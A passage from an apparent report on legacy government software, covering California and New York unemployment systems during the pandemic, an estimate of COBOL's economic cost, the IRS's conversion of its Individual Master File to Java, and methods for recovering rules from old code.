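The department hired quickly, but new employees could not do the work that was holding up payments. Learning to process claims took about six months and an 800-page training manual. Recomputing a benefit was harder. An entry-level technician needed three years of experience, schooling and testing to reach the next grade. The department increased its recomputation staff from 42 to 557, but on several days the strike team saw no work in the queue for the new employees. Recomputations took two to five times as long as in January, partly because experienced staff were training the new employees.

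In *Recoding America* (2023), Pahlka describes a claims processor who kept deferring to colleagues because he was the "new guy", even though he had worked there for 17 years. The anecdote shows how long it took to learn the system, but his more experienced colleagues could still answer the questions. California had people who could state its rules, but too few to apply them to millions of claims. It also had 800 pages of written instructions, but a manual that long is little help to someone who needs an answer during a phone call.

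The group that the strike team called the "macro team" is a better sign that rules were at risk of being lost. It used macros, small scripts that carry out a series of steps automatically, to work with the mainframe without rewriting its programs. Employees from line workers to executives said this group, not the mainframe programmers, was their main hope for launching the new federal programs. Richardson and Pahlka judged the team "indispensable" and credited one employee with the libraries of macros it relied on. They recommended buying more of the same workstations because trying to upgrade the setup might destroy it. Anyone who later tried to work out California's rules from the mainframe code alone could miss whatever these scripts did.

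Most of the manual work, however, came from rules the department knew well. Identity checks accounted for 78% of the claims sent to staff. One check stopped a claim if the applicant gave a middle initial and the Social Security Administration's records showed no middle name. An internal report listed the reasons for manual review, but only the first reason for each claim. The strike team urged the department to switch off the least useful checks until a new identity service was ready. The department delayed because it believed the checks prevented fraud.

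The manual identity checks seem to have prevented very little fraud. Of 183,167 cases in the identity database from May to July, reviewers judged 804 to be impostors, which is 0.44% (the strike team's report misprints this as .04%). The appeals board overturned 53% of the identity decisions that claimants appealed in the first half of 2020. The department was right that organized fraud was a serious threat, and new PUA claims rose suspiciously to almost 120,000 a day at the end of August. But the fraudulent claims then in the news had gone through the automated process, which did not include these manual checks. Richardson and Pahlka estimated that switching the checks off when they first advised it would have kept hundreds of thousands of claims out of manual processing. As with Michigan's fraud findings, officials could have stated the rule but had not measured its effects.

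### New York's workarounds

New York went into the pandemic with an old unemployment system that its Department of Labor had failed to replace. The State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit in November 2022. According to his press release, carried in InsuranceNewsNet's *DiNapoli* (2022), ad hoc workarounds for the old system weakened oversight and contributed to improper payments estimated in the billions of dollars. Newsday reported that fraud cost an estimated $11 billion in the 2020–21 fiscal year and that the department had failed to heed warnings about the system. According to WXXI News (2022), the department replied that the Comptroller had overlooked the efforts of its "unsung heroes", who had worked 10 to 12 hours a day, seven days a week.

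Reportedly, only one employee understood some functions of New York's unemployment system. If so, the state could have lost its knowledge of those rules when that person left. But the State Comptroller's summary of the audit does not mention this employee. It describes weak oversight and management that left the labor department less able to reduce risks in processing claims. The department also refused to give the auditors comprehensive data, which makes it harder to rule anything out.

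New York paid claims quickly under one of the new programs, PEUC. The federal inspector general studied 12 states in depth against the usual federal standard, which is to pay 87% of claimants within 21 days. Only Illinois and New York met it for PEUC, and New York missed it for the other two programs. New York's staff evidently knew the old system well enough to add weeks of benefits to existing claims. The workarounds may have made this possible while weakening fraud controls. They may also have added new rules that nobody wrote down, as the workarounds in Colorado's offices did, but the published findings contain no example.

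### Comparing states with old and new systems

Single states cannot show how much an old system mattered, because every state was overwhelmed. The U.S. Department of Labor Office of Inspector General therefore compared states that had finished modernizing their systems with states that were still planning to. It measured the time from the CARES Act's passage to the first payment under each program:

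| Program | What the state had to do | Average time, all reporting states | Lead of modernized states |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEUC | Extend benefits that had run out | 50 days | 15 days |
| PUA | Pay people outside the regular program | 38 days | 8 days |
| FPUC | Add $600 to each weekly payment | 25 days | None |

The pattern is roughly what one would expect if old code was hard to change. Modernized states had the largest lead in extending existing benefits, which probably required changing the rules for when a claim ends. Their lead was smaller with PUA, for which states were often building something new, and they had no lead in paying the flat $600, which a state could add to any regular claim.

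The comparison, though, leaves out states that were partway through modernizing, and its averages don't adjust for how hard the pandemic hit each state or how many staff each state had. The 15-day delay could also have occurred if programmers understood the old code perfectly but needed longer to change and test it. Officials in 17 of 50 states said that their systems were not sufficient to carry out parts of the act, but that could also be true of systems their programmers understood.

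The inspector general blamed staffing and federal guidance as well as old technology. Before the act, the 12 states had an average of 816 employees working on unemployment insurance. By the end of July they had an average of 1,539 employees and 1,444 contractors, many of whom must have been new to the work. State officials complained that later federal guidance reinterpreted points they had thought were final, and that eligibility rules for PUA kept changing while they were building the program. In those cases the authorised rule was unsettled, so better documentation by the states would not have supplied it. Old systems also struggled with the number of claims. State representatives told GAO in 2020 that relatively few states had tested whether their systems could handle very large volumes.

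In 2023 GAO asked officials in eight states what was making it hard to replace their systems. Their answers included:

| Difficulty | States reporting it |
|---|---|
| Too few staff to support modernization | 7 of 8 |
| Lack of staff with the necessary expertise | 6 of 8 |
| Legal requirements that were difficult to implement | 3 of 8 |
| Contractors who did not know state laws, requirements and existing systems | 2 of 8 |
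| Complexity of the program's business rules | 1 of 8 |

The lack of expert staff in six states is weak evidence that knowledge of the old rules had disappeared, because "expertise" in GAO's interviews covered several things. One state lacked people who knew about security and cloud computing, which is unrelated to the old rules. Officials in two others said that staff who knew the legacy system might retire and would be hard to replace, so those staff were still there. Only one state named the complexity of the rules themselves.

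This probably understates the problem. GAO did not choose the eight states to represent the country, and officials can only report difficulties they have noticed. An agency may not discover that it cannot explain a rule until a programmer tries to rebuild it, and two of the eight states had barely begun planning. The shortage of experts also predated the pandemic. In GAO's 2012 review, seven of nine states said they lacked workers with the expertise to manage modernization, when far fewer people were claiming benefits than in 2020.

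### Navarrete's estimate of what COBOL cost

Michael Navarrete, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, has made the most detailed attempt to measure the effect of old systems. In a May 2026 draft, he divided the states into 28 that used COBOL to process benefits in 2020 and 22 that did not. He classified them mainly from news articles, emails with state officials and information from the national association of state workforce agencies. He then compared how consumers' credit and debit card spending changed in the two groups after the federal emergency declaration of March 13, 2020.

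The method is called difference-in-differences. If spending fell by 6 points in states without COBOL and by 9 points in states with it, the estimated effect of COBOL would be the extra 3 points. In simplified form, Navarrete fits this equation for each state and day:

spending = state effect + day effect + β × (COBOL state, after March 13) + controls + error

The state effect accounts for lasting differences between states, and the day effect accounts for events that affected all of them at once. β is then the extra change in spending in COBOL states, compared with the others, after the emergency began. It measures the effect of COBOL only if spending in the two groups would otherwise have moved in parallel.

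Without controls, spending fell 4.1 percentage points more in the COBOL states. However, these states lean Democratic, and Navarrete found that their residents spent more time at home during the pandemic, so they would probably have spent less even with perfect unemployment systems. Controlling for each state's 2016 Republican vote share reduces the gap by about a third, to 2.8 points, which is his preferred estimate. Other controls bring it to between 2.4 and 2.8. Since vote share is only a rough guide to how cautious people were, differences in caution may also explain part of the remaining gap.

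Navarrete also measured payment delays by the share of first payments made more than 70 days after the claim. This share rose 2.1 percentage points more in COBOL states than in other states, or about 4 points more with the fullest set of controls. COBOL states had done slightly better on this measure before the pandemic, which suggests that their systems could handle ordinary work. But in the average state, about 18.7% of first payments from June to December 2020 took more than 70 days. An extra 2.1 points is roughly a ninth of that, so most of these delays would have happened without COBOL.

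The spending estimate looks large beside the estimate for delays. Navarrete cites research by the economist Peter Ganong and colleagues, who found that the $600 supplement raised total spending by 2.7%. COBOL would then have reduced spending by about as much as the entire supplement increased it, even though only a few more claimants in every hundred faced very long delays. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Navarrete's covers only card spending and includes the losses that spread through a local economy when people have less to spend. It could also reflect people who gave up trying to file, who are missing from the data on delays. Even so, late payments seem unlikely to account for all of the 2.8-point reduction.

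Some of the detailed results support his explanation. The richest quarter of consumers, who were least likely to lose their jobs, showed no clear effect, while spending in the two middle quarters fell by 3.2 and 2.7 points more in COBOL states. Both groups of states also received similar amounts per person from three other large aid programs. The poorest quarter, which includes many people who needed the benefits, showed no strong effect, which fits his explanation less well. Navarrete calculates that COBOL states' failure to modernize cost at least $40 billion in output between April and July 2020, but he gets this figure by applying the 2.8 points to four months of spending, so it depends on the same assumptions.

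Even if the estimate is right, COBOL itself may have caused little of the harm. Navarrete does not attribute the whole difference to the language. He notes that it can perform the same tasks as a modern one, and he treats it as a proxy for an antiquated system. States that still used COBOL were also more likely to have mainframes, and to have websites that were hard to use, especially on a phone. His comparison cannot distinguish states that had forgotten their rules from states whose websites kept crashing.

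Navarrete's account of Wisconsin is the most relevant to lost rules. The state's benefit system had grown to about 8.6 million lines of code over 50 years. In 2020 it rejected more than 250,000 claims, compared with between 50,000 and 100,000 in earlier years, and a person had to deal with each one. The unit responsible grew from 16 people to 140. So much accumulated code makes it difficult to see what a change will affect. But Navarrete attributes the extra work largely to the complexity of the new federal programs, and he does not report that staff were unable to explain why the system had rejected a claim.

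Replacing COBOL did not guarantee a good result. Florida had already replaced it but was one of five states and territories for which the federal website showed no PUA or PEUC claims between late March and August 1, 2020. Together, the state comparisons make it likely that old systems slowed payments, by days or weeks in many places, but they do not show that forgotten rules were the reason.

### The flat $600 supplement

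Old software may also have influenced the CARES Act itself. According to Navarrete, many policymakers wanted to raise the percentage of lost wages that benefits replace, but they knew that changing the state systems would be difficult and would greatly delay the money. They chose the same $600 for everyone instead. Navarrete's source is a personal communication from Wendell Primus, who was senior policy advisor to House Speaker Nancy Pelosi. Primus was well placed to know, but one participant's account doesn't establish why Congress voted as it did.

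State computers could calculate a percentage of wages, though people sometimes summarize this story by saying they could not. State systems do such a calculation for every new claim when they divide the best quarter's wages by 26. The difficulty was in changing dozens of different formulas, each with its own caps and exceptions, and testing them all within weeks.

The invented program from earlier shows why a flat amount was easier. A programmer could add $600 to the payment after line 500 without understanding the lines above it. The claimant with $9,100 in her best quarter would receive $350 + $600 = $950 a week. Her average wage had been $9,100 ÷ 13 = $700 a week, so she would get about 136% of her old pay. In that state, anyone who had earned less than $1,100 a week would be better off on benefits while the supplement lasted. The median real recipient in 2020 also got more from unemployment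 insurance than from their previous job.

Suppose Congress had instead ordered states to replace all of a worker's lost wages. The programmer would have to decide what to do about the unexplained $12 deduction for employer class 7. Raising the class 7 claimant's benefit from $338 to her full wage of $700 would cancel the deduction. Doubling her benefit, which would be correct for most claimants with the same wages, would pay her $676 and double the deduction to $24. To choose correctly, the programmer would need to know why the deduction existed. A state with many such lines of code would have reason to prefer a flat amount.

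It is unknown whether this happened in any real state. Legislators could have feared that changing the software would be slow even if every agency had fully understood its code. They seem to have adjusted the policy to what they thought the computers could do, like the Massachusetts officials whom technology specialists talked out of expensive policies. Their caution was reasonable, given that states took an average of 25 days to start paying even the flat $600.

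### State modernization in 2026

The June 2023 count of 34 states and territories with legacy systems appears to be the most recent. Some have probably replaced theirs since. Of the eight states in GAO's 2023 review, Maine and Pennsylvania had completed their projects. Texas planned to finish in 2024, Arkansas, Nevada and Tennessee in 2025, and Delaware in 2026, while Ohio had not set a date for its benefits system.

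Earlier plans of this kind often ran late or failed. In 2012, Tennessee expected to have a new benefits system by May 2015, but didn't complete it until 2016. Wyoming, Colorado, Arizona and North Dakota tried to build a shared system, but their contractor could not deliver one that satisfied them. Only Wyoming was still in the group when the system went into use in 2019.

Federal money for the work has also shrunk. Congress provided $2 billion in 2021 to improve unemployment systems and prevent fraud, then took back $1 billion in June 2023. Grants for modernizing state technology fell from a planned $600 million to $200 million, according to Navarrete. In 2021 the federal inspector general recommended that the Labor Department keep working with states on modular tools that could handle sudden surges in claims. AI Analytics (2021), which republishes federal oversight data, lists that recommendation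 as open.

Nevada completed a new system in 2015 and Tennessee in 2016, but by 2021 both had started modernizing again. For each new project, someone has to state the program's rules again, and the previous project should have left a written account to start from. But one of GAO's eight states reported that it lacked proper documentation of its earlier modernization efforts.

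## The IRS Individual Master File

Federal auditors have spent years following the IRS's attempts to rewrite the Individual Master File, so this is probably the best-documented case of an agency trying to recover rules from old code. States that replaced their unemployment systems seem to have left little public record of how they worked out what the old code did.

The file's assembly-language programs have been running since 1963, according to *The Individual Tax Processing Engine Project Is Making Progress* (2020) by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the IRS. In *Modernizing tax processing systems* (2022), Nancy Sieger, then the IRS's chief information officer, described how planes once carried magnetic tapes every week to Martinsburg, where a storage rack the size of a living room held data on every taxpayer in the country. The IRS replaced that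 equipment long ago and now uses current mainframes, but many of the programs are still in assembly language.

The programs, called runs, process accounts in batches, one run after another. Early runs prepare the incoming tax data. Runs 12 and 15 then post each transaction to an account, settle the account, and analyze it to determine whether the taxpayer should get a refund or a notice, according to an IRS privacy assessment (2024). These two runs contain most of the tax logic.

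Federal News Network says the Individual Master File has 200,000 lines of code. TIGTA counts about 961,000, including about 146,000 active lines in Runs 12 and 15. The 200,000 figure probably comes from the project to replace those two runs. The IRS put the size of that project at 214,000 lines, made up of the 146,000 it had to convert and the equivalent of 68,000 for supporting software.

Some of this code is hard to read even for someone who knows assembly language, because it changes its own instructions while it runs. In the invented benefit program, line 400 always subtracts $12 for employer class 7. If that program could modify itself, an earlier instruction could overwrite the 12 with a 15, or replace the subtraction with an instruction that does nothing. Someone reading line 400 on paper would then see a $12 deduction that the machine never makes. TIGTA does not say how much of the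 file works this way, but it mentions several irregular coding conventions that modern languages do not have.

There are also many cases to follow. The invented program has six logical paths, or routes a case can take through the code, because a benefit can be below the floor, above the cap or in between, and the employer can be in class 7 or not. Sieger counted more than 6,000 paths in the core tax code, which had built up over 40 years of changes in tax law. Some paths were used only once every ten years, so a programmer could spend a whole career at the IRS and see one used three or four times.

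Few people could read the file's core programs. TIGTA reported that assembly programmers could take years to become proficient in their logic. Sieger described a "small cadre of experts" who had to update the existing system each year while also helping to replace it.

### CADE and CADE 2

The first replacement, the Customer Account Data Engine (CADE), was supposed to take over taxpayers' accounts in stages, starting with the simplest returns. The IRS stopped it in 2009 and chartered a successor, CADE 2, the same year. CADE's end is weak evidence that the IRS had lost track of the rules in its software, because a project that large can fail over money, management or technology even when everyone understands the old code.

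CADE 2 includes a modern database that holds the master file's data, but the IRS also had to rewrite the programs that calculate tax accounts. In April 2016 it set up the Individual Tax Processing Engine project to move Runs 12 and 15 into Java, a modern language whose programmers are easy to find. The new programs were supposed to do everything the old ones did.

GAO's *IRS Is Developing a New Modernization Framework* (2025) reports that the milestone for replacing selected functions of the master file slipped by nine years, from 2014 to 2023. The IRS spent part of that time deciding how to translate the code.

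### Jian Wang's converter

In 2014 the IRS began building the Auto-Translator Tool, software to turn the assembly language into Java automatically. TIGTA does not name the inventor, but the method is evidently that of Jian Wang, an IRS manager whose work Federal News Network followed for several years. The IRS patented Wang's process, and Terry Milholland, then its chief information officer, supported it.

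The tool scanned the old code line by line and worked out where each program kept its data in memory. It then looked for recurring patterns of instructions, rewrote them in an intermediate language, and turned the result into Java. To check the translation, it compared the results of the Java and assembly code byte by byte.

A translation like this can be exact and still be hard to understand. Here are two invented Java versions of line 400, the first close to what a literal translation from assembly language might produce and the second as a programmer might write it:

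```
if (mem[2084] == 7) reg5 = reg5 - 12;

if (employerClass == 7) weeklyBenefit = weeklyBenefit - 12;
```

Both versions pay the class 7 claimant $338. But a Java programmer could maintain the first version for years without learning that it had anything to do with employers.

Three reviews of the tool found problems of this kind. In October 2015 the MITRE Corporation, a nonprofit that advises the government, concluded that the Java would reproduce the old program's design and be needlessly complex and impossible to maintain. It also found that the tool would perform too poorly to meet the schedule and that the Java did not adequately capture the business rules in the old code. MITRE may have meant that the rules were in the Java but hard to pick out, since a program that gives the same results must apply the same rules. In December 2016 the IRS's own developers found the converted code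 for Run 12 more complex than the original assembly language. Programmers would also still have had to learn how IBM mainframes work, which the move to Java was partly meant to make unnecessary. In July 2017 Deloitte advised the IRS to use the converted code only as an aid to writing new programs, and the IRS took this advice that September.

Around 2021, Darrell White, the IRS executive in charge of CADE 2, defended the decision in comments to Federal News Network. He called the conversion technology "really genius" and agreed that the Java it produced would run and be "functionally equivalent" to the old code. But he said the IRS could not hire an ordinary Java programmer and expect that person to understand the converted code.

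Milholland puts more weight on personnel. In Federal News Network's *2018 could be the year the IRS crosses the final frontier*, he said the team had just reached the stage of converting assembly language to Java when Wang left. Milholland's own appointment ended at the same time, so the tool lost both its inventor and its main sponsor. Losing both may have mattered as much as the reviews. It also suggests that the tool depended heavily on one person, the same weakness the IRS was trying to escape in its assembly code.

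Wang had estimated that 15 people could finish the job in two years. The IRS plan ran for six years, to 2024, and four teams added partway through had a total of 40 people. But Wang's team would have delivered a program that did the same thing in another language, while the IRS wanted one that its future staff could change. Wang's estimate was also never tested. The team would have had to check the Java against thousands of other assembly modules, and testing later took the IRS longer than it expected even with code that people had written to be readable.

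White's argument is strong because tax law changes every year. If Congress stopped changing the tax code, the IRS could have run either the converted program or the assembly language indefinitely without understanding it. But if the invented state repealed the $12 deduction from July 1, a programmer with the second line of Java could make the change in minutes, while a programmer with the first would have to find out what is stored at position 2084 in memory. If the people who knew had retired by then, the agency would have lost track of the rule, even though the new program worked perfectly.

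Still, converting first would have ended the dependence on assembly language sooner, and programmers could then have cleaned up the Java a piece at a time, checking after each change that the results stayed the same. The IRS kept part of this approach by giving the converted Java to the teams that wrote the new programs. Nobody can say whether converting first and interpreting later would have been cheaper, since the IRS did not try it. But the IRS would still have had to interpret the code, and it would have needed many of the same experts.

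### Logic harvesting

The IRS's name for its chosen method is **logic harvesting**, which means reading the old code block by block, documenting its rules, and writing new code from them. White said that the agency had looked at several commercial products and then designed its own approach. From his description and TIGTA's, the work went roughly like this:

1. The project chose a real situation that the master file handles, such as a payment, a tax assessment or an adjustment.
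2. It identified the groups of assembly-language lines involved, which it called building blocks.
3. A team worked out what each block did and wrote down the rules. Many of these readers were contractors, including retired IRS employees who had come back.
4. Architects and senior Java developers designed a new program that would meet those requirements.
5. Other teams wrote the Java, which then went into testing.

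For line 400 of the invented program, the readers in step 3 might write, "If the employer is in class 7, subtract $12 after applying the floor and the cap." If the designers then moved the deduction ahead of the floor, the new system would no longer match the old one.

Nobody in this process has to ask why the deduction exists. White said that the IRS was extracting the logic of the old code rather than coding the tax law from scratch. Harvesting therefore recovers operative rules. If one of them differs from the authorised rule, it will pass into the new system unless a reader happens to notice. Coding from the statute would avoid this, but the programmers would have to rediscover every lawful interpretation and exception the agency had adopted since the 1960s.

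The readers also had to separate tax rules from the limitations of old computers. The master file uses two programs, Runs 12 and 15, partly because each can hold only one tax module in memory at a time. A tax module is the part of a taxpayer's account that covers one type of tax for one period. The Java programs can hold all of a taxpayer's modules at once, and the IRS expects to be able to merge Runs 12 and 15. No tax law requires the split, but a reader who did not know about the memory limit might mistake the sequence of steps for a legal requirement and preserve it.

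TIGTA's figures suggest that interpreting the old code was slower than writing the new. Between late January 2018 and early September 2019, the teams converted 24,982 lines of assembly language, or about 1,300 a month. Progress was slow partly because the project had not identified enough building blocks, so the architects could not give the programmers complete designs. In the summer of 2019, managers largely stopped conversion to build up a supply of blocks and train new staff, and the teams converted only 538 lines in ten weeks. From early September 2019 until June 2020, they converted another 43,202 lines, or about 4,700 a month. Some of the improvement must have come from the 40 extra people the project had permission to add, so it is unclear from the figures how much was due to the better supply of blocks.

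The law kept changing in the meantime. The Tax Cuts and Jobs Act of 2017 required wider and deeper changes to the master file than a normal year's legislation, which added five months to the schedule. A government shutdown delayed the arrival of new staff and added another five months. By the time White gave his interview, the teams had converted close to 60% of the code. Sieger put the figure at over 90% in July 2022.

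An IRS technology official quoted in Nextgov/FCW's *IRS is evaluating its tech investments and modernization* (2025) said that reliance on outside contractors had drastically raised the cost of modernization, and pointed to the number of contractors and hand-offs needed to deliver a single program. Each hand-off during logic harvesting is also a chance to misunderstand a rule.

It is less clear how well the IRS kept the knowledge it had paid for. In 2020 TIGTA examined 58 of the new Java files, about 42,000 lines, and found that the opening comments were incomplete or missing in every file, with the comment field blank in 14. The IRS replied that this did not affect how the code ran but could make maintenance less efficient. These comments should mainly give a file's name, version and date, and the harvesting teams documented the tax rules separately. However, the IRS stated in its 2024 privacy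 assessment that the new engine had no data dictionary, a list explaining what each field in a system means. A programmer in 2050 will need to find the harvesting teams' documents and work out which lines of Java they describe.

### Testing the new engine against the old one

The IRS tested its readers' work by running the old and new programs on the same tax data and comparing their output. TIGTA's *The Individual Tax Processing Engine Project Is Progressing, but Risks Remain* (2024) describes High-Volume Functional Testing, a method the IRS invented for this project to check both that the results matched and that the new programs ran fast enough. Speed was the easier problem to fix. In October 2023 the new engine took 4.6 hours to do a job with a three-hour limit, and the IRS solved this by giving it a larger share of the mainframe.

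The project sorted mismatches into three categories. The first was mistakes in the new Java code. The second was problems in the master file's own logic or data, some of which were only format inconsistencies, harmless in ordinary use. The third, "acceptable differences," covered mismatches that the IRS decided to leave alone after checking that they would not disrupt other systems. In the invented example, if a new program paid a class 7 claimant $350 instead of $338, the mismatch would belong in the first category. TIGTA's text does not give the number of mismatches in each category, which would be a good measure of how accurately the teams had read the old code.

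The second category shows that the IRS also learned something about the old system from the comparison. But the comparison could reveal only problems that made the two programs' results differ. If both programs took $12 from people legally entitled to it, the results would match and nobody would record a defect.

The IRS divides its processing year into cycles, most of them a week long. The staff who run the tax programs chose key cycles to test that covered different kinds of work, such as refunds, the peak filing season, complicated returns filed after an extension, and the end of the year. This was sensible, but a code path used once in ten years would probably not appear in any of these cycles unless someone made up a test case for it.

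After testing, the IRS planned to begin parallel operations, in which the new engine would run alongside the old one under working conditions. The engine first had to complete 38 cycles with no defects. In September 2023 the project reported that it would not meet this condition by the planned start in April 2024. That November the chief information officer verbally approved a plan to test all the key cycles, fix as many defects as possible, and start parallel operations in April anyway.

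The project's own briefing listed the risks. Parallel operations would run from April to December 2024 and miss the peak filing season, so the new engine would not handle a peak season until after it had taken over. The end-of-year cycles would not be fully tested before the switch in January 2025, and staff might still be fixing any defects in them that summer. The team would also have to resolve problems from two kinds of testing at once, while keeping the old system ready in case the new one failed.

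In December 2023 the IRS closed the official entry for this schedule risk, so the risk no longer appeared in the quarterly reports to Congress. TIGTA concluded that the IRS should have kept the entry open because the defects remained. The IRS added a new entry in June 2024.

The IRS ran the old and new engines in parallel in 2024, according to Washington Technology's *Inside the IRS push for digital transformation* (2024). That autumn, Commissioner Danny Werfel postponed the switch to the new engine until the summer of 2025 "out of an abundance of caution," Government Executive (2024) reported. The IRS had estimated that a six-month delay could cost up to $70 million, about a quarter of the $267 million it spent on modernizing the master file in fiscal year 2024. The delay gave the IRS time to run both engines through the spring 2025 filing season, but it does not appear to have published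 the results of that comparison.

The new engine took over in 2025. According to the Treasury Department's *FY 2027 Internal Revenue Service Capital Investment Plan*, the Java versions of Runs 12 and 15 have worked consistently in production since the middle of that year. That was about three years after Sieger reported that over 90% of the code had been converted, so writing down what the old code seemed to do and turning that into Java was only part of the job.

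### Whether the rules were ever unrecoverable

The rules in Runs 12 and 15 were expensive to recover, but there is no sign that they were unrecoverable. The IRS had the source code and a working copy of the program throughout, so it never met the conditions for permanently losing a rule.

Most of these rules were probably not lost even in the weaker sense that nobody could state them in time. The IRS updated the master file for every filing season, including the one after the 2017 tax act, and programmers could not have done that without understanding the parts they were changing. They may have understood much less about parts that no recent law had touched, and any rule that nobody could have explained at short notice was most likely in a rarely used path. Retired employees came back to read the code, which suggests that current staff could not read all of it themselves. TIGTA and GAO describe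 missed schedules and staff shortages at length, but they report no block of code that the teams gave up on.

It is hard to say how much the IRS spent on recovering the rules. GAO reports that the agency had spent $2 billion on modernizing the master file by September 2024, but that figure also covers the new database and other projects, and much of the rest would have been spent on programming and testing even if a perfect manual had existed. Although the source code for the two programs was never missing, nearly eight years passed between the choice of logic harvesting and the switch to the new engine.

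Recovery also depended on timing, because in 2018 the IRS could still hire back assembly programmers. An agency that started the same work twenty years later would have the same source code but might first have to spend years training people to read it. Neither White nor TIGTA describes the teams recording the legal authority for a rule or the reason for it, so a future reader may know exactly what the new engine does but still have to search elsewhere to learn why.

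### The remaining code in 2026

The IRS had not retired the Individual Master File by 2026, because Runs 12 and 15 are only part of it. The Treasury plan from spring 2026 reports that the IRS has converted several of the earlier runs, 6 to 11, and put them into use. But it lists Runs 2 to 11 as still to be completed, followed by the runs that finalize accounts. Logic harvesting continues on some of the remaining code.

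No firm end date seems to be public. In September 2024 the IRS planned to finish in fiscal year 2028. It paused its 23 modernization programs in March 2025, stopped sending Congress quarterly progress reports in April, and in June showed GAO a draft list of nine initiatives to replace the programs. The next year, GAO's director for information technology said the agency still had not provided details of its new plan, according to Government Executive's *IRS lacks transparent plans to leverage tech* (2026). One IRS technology employee told Nextgov/FCW that staff used to have access to detailed strategic plans, but that the current ones were very abstract.

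In a letter to the IRS, Moore and DelBene (2025) and nine other House members wrote that they were told at a Treasury briefing in May 2025 that the agency was abandoning efforts to modernize the source code and would maintain the old systems. The later Treasury plan is more specific and reports conversions that the IRS has since put into use. The briefing took place during the pause, so the speakers may have described a decision that the agency later reversed, or they may have meant something narrower.

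IRS leaders have said they want to use generative AI to convert old code into modern languages, and in 2025 they set a goal of finishing most modernization within two years. The published record of the master file shows little of this. In June 2024 the IRS stated that the project for Runs 12 and 15 involved no AI, and by then people had done most of that conversion. The Treasury plan says the agency has since used AI-assisted tools to improve the performance of the Java in the earlier runs, but it does not report using AI to work out what the assembly language means. In April 2026 an IRS technology employee told Nextgov/FCW that managers were "shoving AI at us" but that staff did not yet have the right tools.

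Moore and DelBene cited 2025 research on how often AI-written code was wrong, but AI has become much better at programming since then. Their questions about how converted code is checked have dated less: who approves it, what qualifications the approvers have, and how the IRS would find hidden errors that standard tests miss. Converting the code faster would not remove the need for the comparisons that occupied the IRS until 2025.

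The IRS is losing the people best able to answer such questions. TIGTA's *Progress of Information Technology Modernization Efforts for Calendar Year 2024* (2025) reports that the agency lost 450 technology employees in February 2025 and put 48 senior ones on leave in March, including 27 who were key managers or had been recruited for their expertise. By mid-December it had lost more than 2,600, or 31% of its technology staff, according to the National Taxpayer Advocate, an independent office within the IRS. The agency also moved more than 1,000 technology employees to its operations office and assigned some of them to help with the filing season.

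Nobody seems to have published how many of those who left could read the master file's assembly language, so the damage to the remaining work is uncertain. Runs 12 and 15 went into production during the year of the cuts, which shows that enough people stayed to finish that part. But according to the Treasury plan, new employees are increasingly unfamiliar with the old languages and data structures, and the staff who know them are eligible to retire.

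After cutting more than a quarter of its workforce in 2025, the IRS hired more than 4,000 people in 2026, though its headcount stayed roughly level that year (Heckman, 2026, *Tax chief pushes 'AI-first IRS' to get more out of agency's workforce*). In the spring, managers told technology staff to expect 175 new colleagues. Any of them assigned to the remaining assembly language may need years to learn it.

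## Recovering rules from old program code

The IRS recovered most of its rules through logic harvesting, which meant paying people to read assembly language. Analysts have other methods and usually combine several, because each misses something. They can trace which lines of a program affect a payment, interview the staff who worked with it, run it on made-up cases, or run it alongside a replacement and compare the results. They can now also ask an AI model to explain the code. The $12 deduction in the invented benefit program is simple enough to show how each method works.

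### Tracing the lines behind a payment

A real benefits program also prints letters, counts claims and updates addresses, and most of its lines have no effect on how much anyone receives. **Program slicing** sets those lines aside. The analyst picks one output and works backward from it, keeping only the lines that can affect it. Suppose the invented program has two more lines at the start:

```
000080  ADD 1 TO CLAIMS-TODAY.
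000090  MOVE CLAIMANT-NAME TO LETTER-NAME.
000100  COMPUTE WEEKLY-BENEFIT = HIGH-QTR-WAGES / 26.
000200  IF WEEKLY-BENEFIT < 100 MOVE 100 TO WEEKLY-BENEFIT.
000300  IF WEEKLY-BENEFIT > 500 MOVE 500 TO WEEKLY-BENEFIT.
000400  IF EMPLOYER-CLASS = 7 SUBTRACT 12 FROM WEEKLY-BENEFIT.
000500  MOVE WEEKLY-BENEFIT TO PAYMENT-AMOUNT.
```

The analyst starts from PAYMENT-AMOUNT, which line 500 copies from WEEKLY-BENEFIT. Lines 100 to 400 can all change WEEKLY-BENEFIT, so the analyst keeps them. Line 100 uses HIGH-QTR-WAGES and line 400 depends on EMPLOYER-CLASS, so the analyst next looks for every line, in this program or any other, that sets either of those. Lines 80 and 90 don't change any of these variables, so the analyst drops them. Software can do this automatically for very large programs.

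The search for EMPLOYER-CLASS may be the most useful part. If it finds another program that puts every cannery in class 7, the analyst learns whom the deduction affects, which line 400 does not show.

Slicing works less well on untidy code. COBOL allows two names to refer to the same place in memory, so a line that seems to change only a letter code may also change the employer class. A tool that keeps every line that might matter can therefore produce a slice nearly as long as the program. Slicing also assumes that the code doesn't change as it runs, but parts of the IRS master file rewrite their own instructions.

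### Interviewing staff

Staff can often explain what a slice leaves unexplained. A retired supervisor might remember that class 7 meant canneries, and that the legislature once treated them differently. Few people can recite the rules of a whole system, so it helps to ask about a particular case, such as a claimant with $9,100 in her best quarter who received $338. Staff may also mention practices that are not in the program, such as clerks entering class 6 to avoid the deduction.

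People's memories are less reliable on the details programmers need. The supervisor may be sure that the deduction ended in the 1990s because the law changed then, even though line 400 still runs every night. Hardly anyone will remember whether the deduction came before or after the cap, because the order affected so few claimants. Analysts therefore have to check what people tell them against the code or the running program.

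### Testing with chosen cases

Testing requires only a copy of the program that runs, kept away from real payments. Two invented claimants who differ only in employer class are enough to reveal the deduction. But a class 7 claimant with $9,100 gets $338 whether the deduction comes before or after the floor and the cap, so a million tests like hers would not establish the order. Two well-chosen tests would:

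| Order of steps in the program | Class 7 claimant with $2,600 | Class 7 claimant with $15,600 |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction, then floor and cap | $100 | $500 |
| Floor, deduction, cap | $88 | $500 |
| Cap, deduction, floor | $100 | $488 |
| Floor and cap, then deduction | $88 | $488 |

The invented program pays $88 and $488, so the deduction must come last. Testers look for cases near limits like these because different versions of a rule are most likely to produce different results there.

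The tester had to suspect a floor, a cap and a deduction before choosing those two cases. Slicing and interviews can supply such suspicions.

### Parallel running and rare cases

Parallel running, which the IRS used for its new tax engine, compares the old and new systems' results on real claimants' or taxpayers' cases, so it can reveal a rule that nobody suspected was there. However, it checks only the situations that arise while both systems are running.

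Suppose each case has a probability *p* of taking a certain path through the code, independently of the other cases. One case misses the path with probability 1 − *p*, so the probability that *N* cases all miss it is:

(1 − *p*)^*N*

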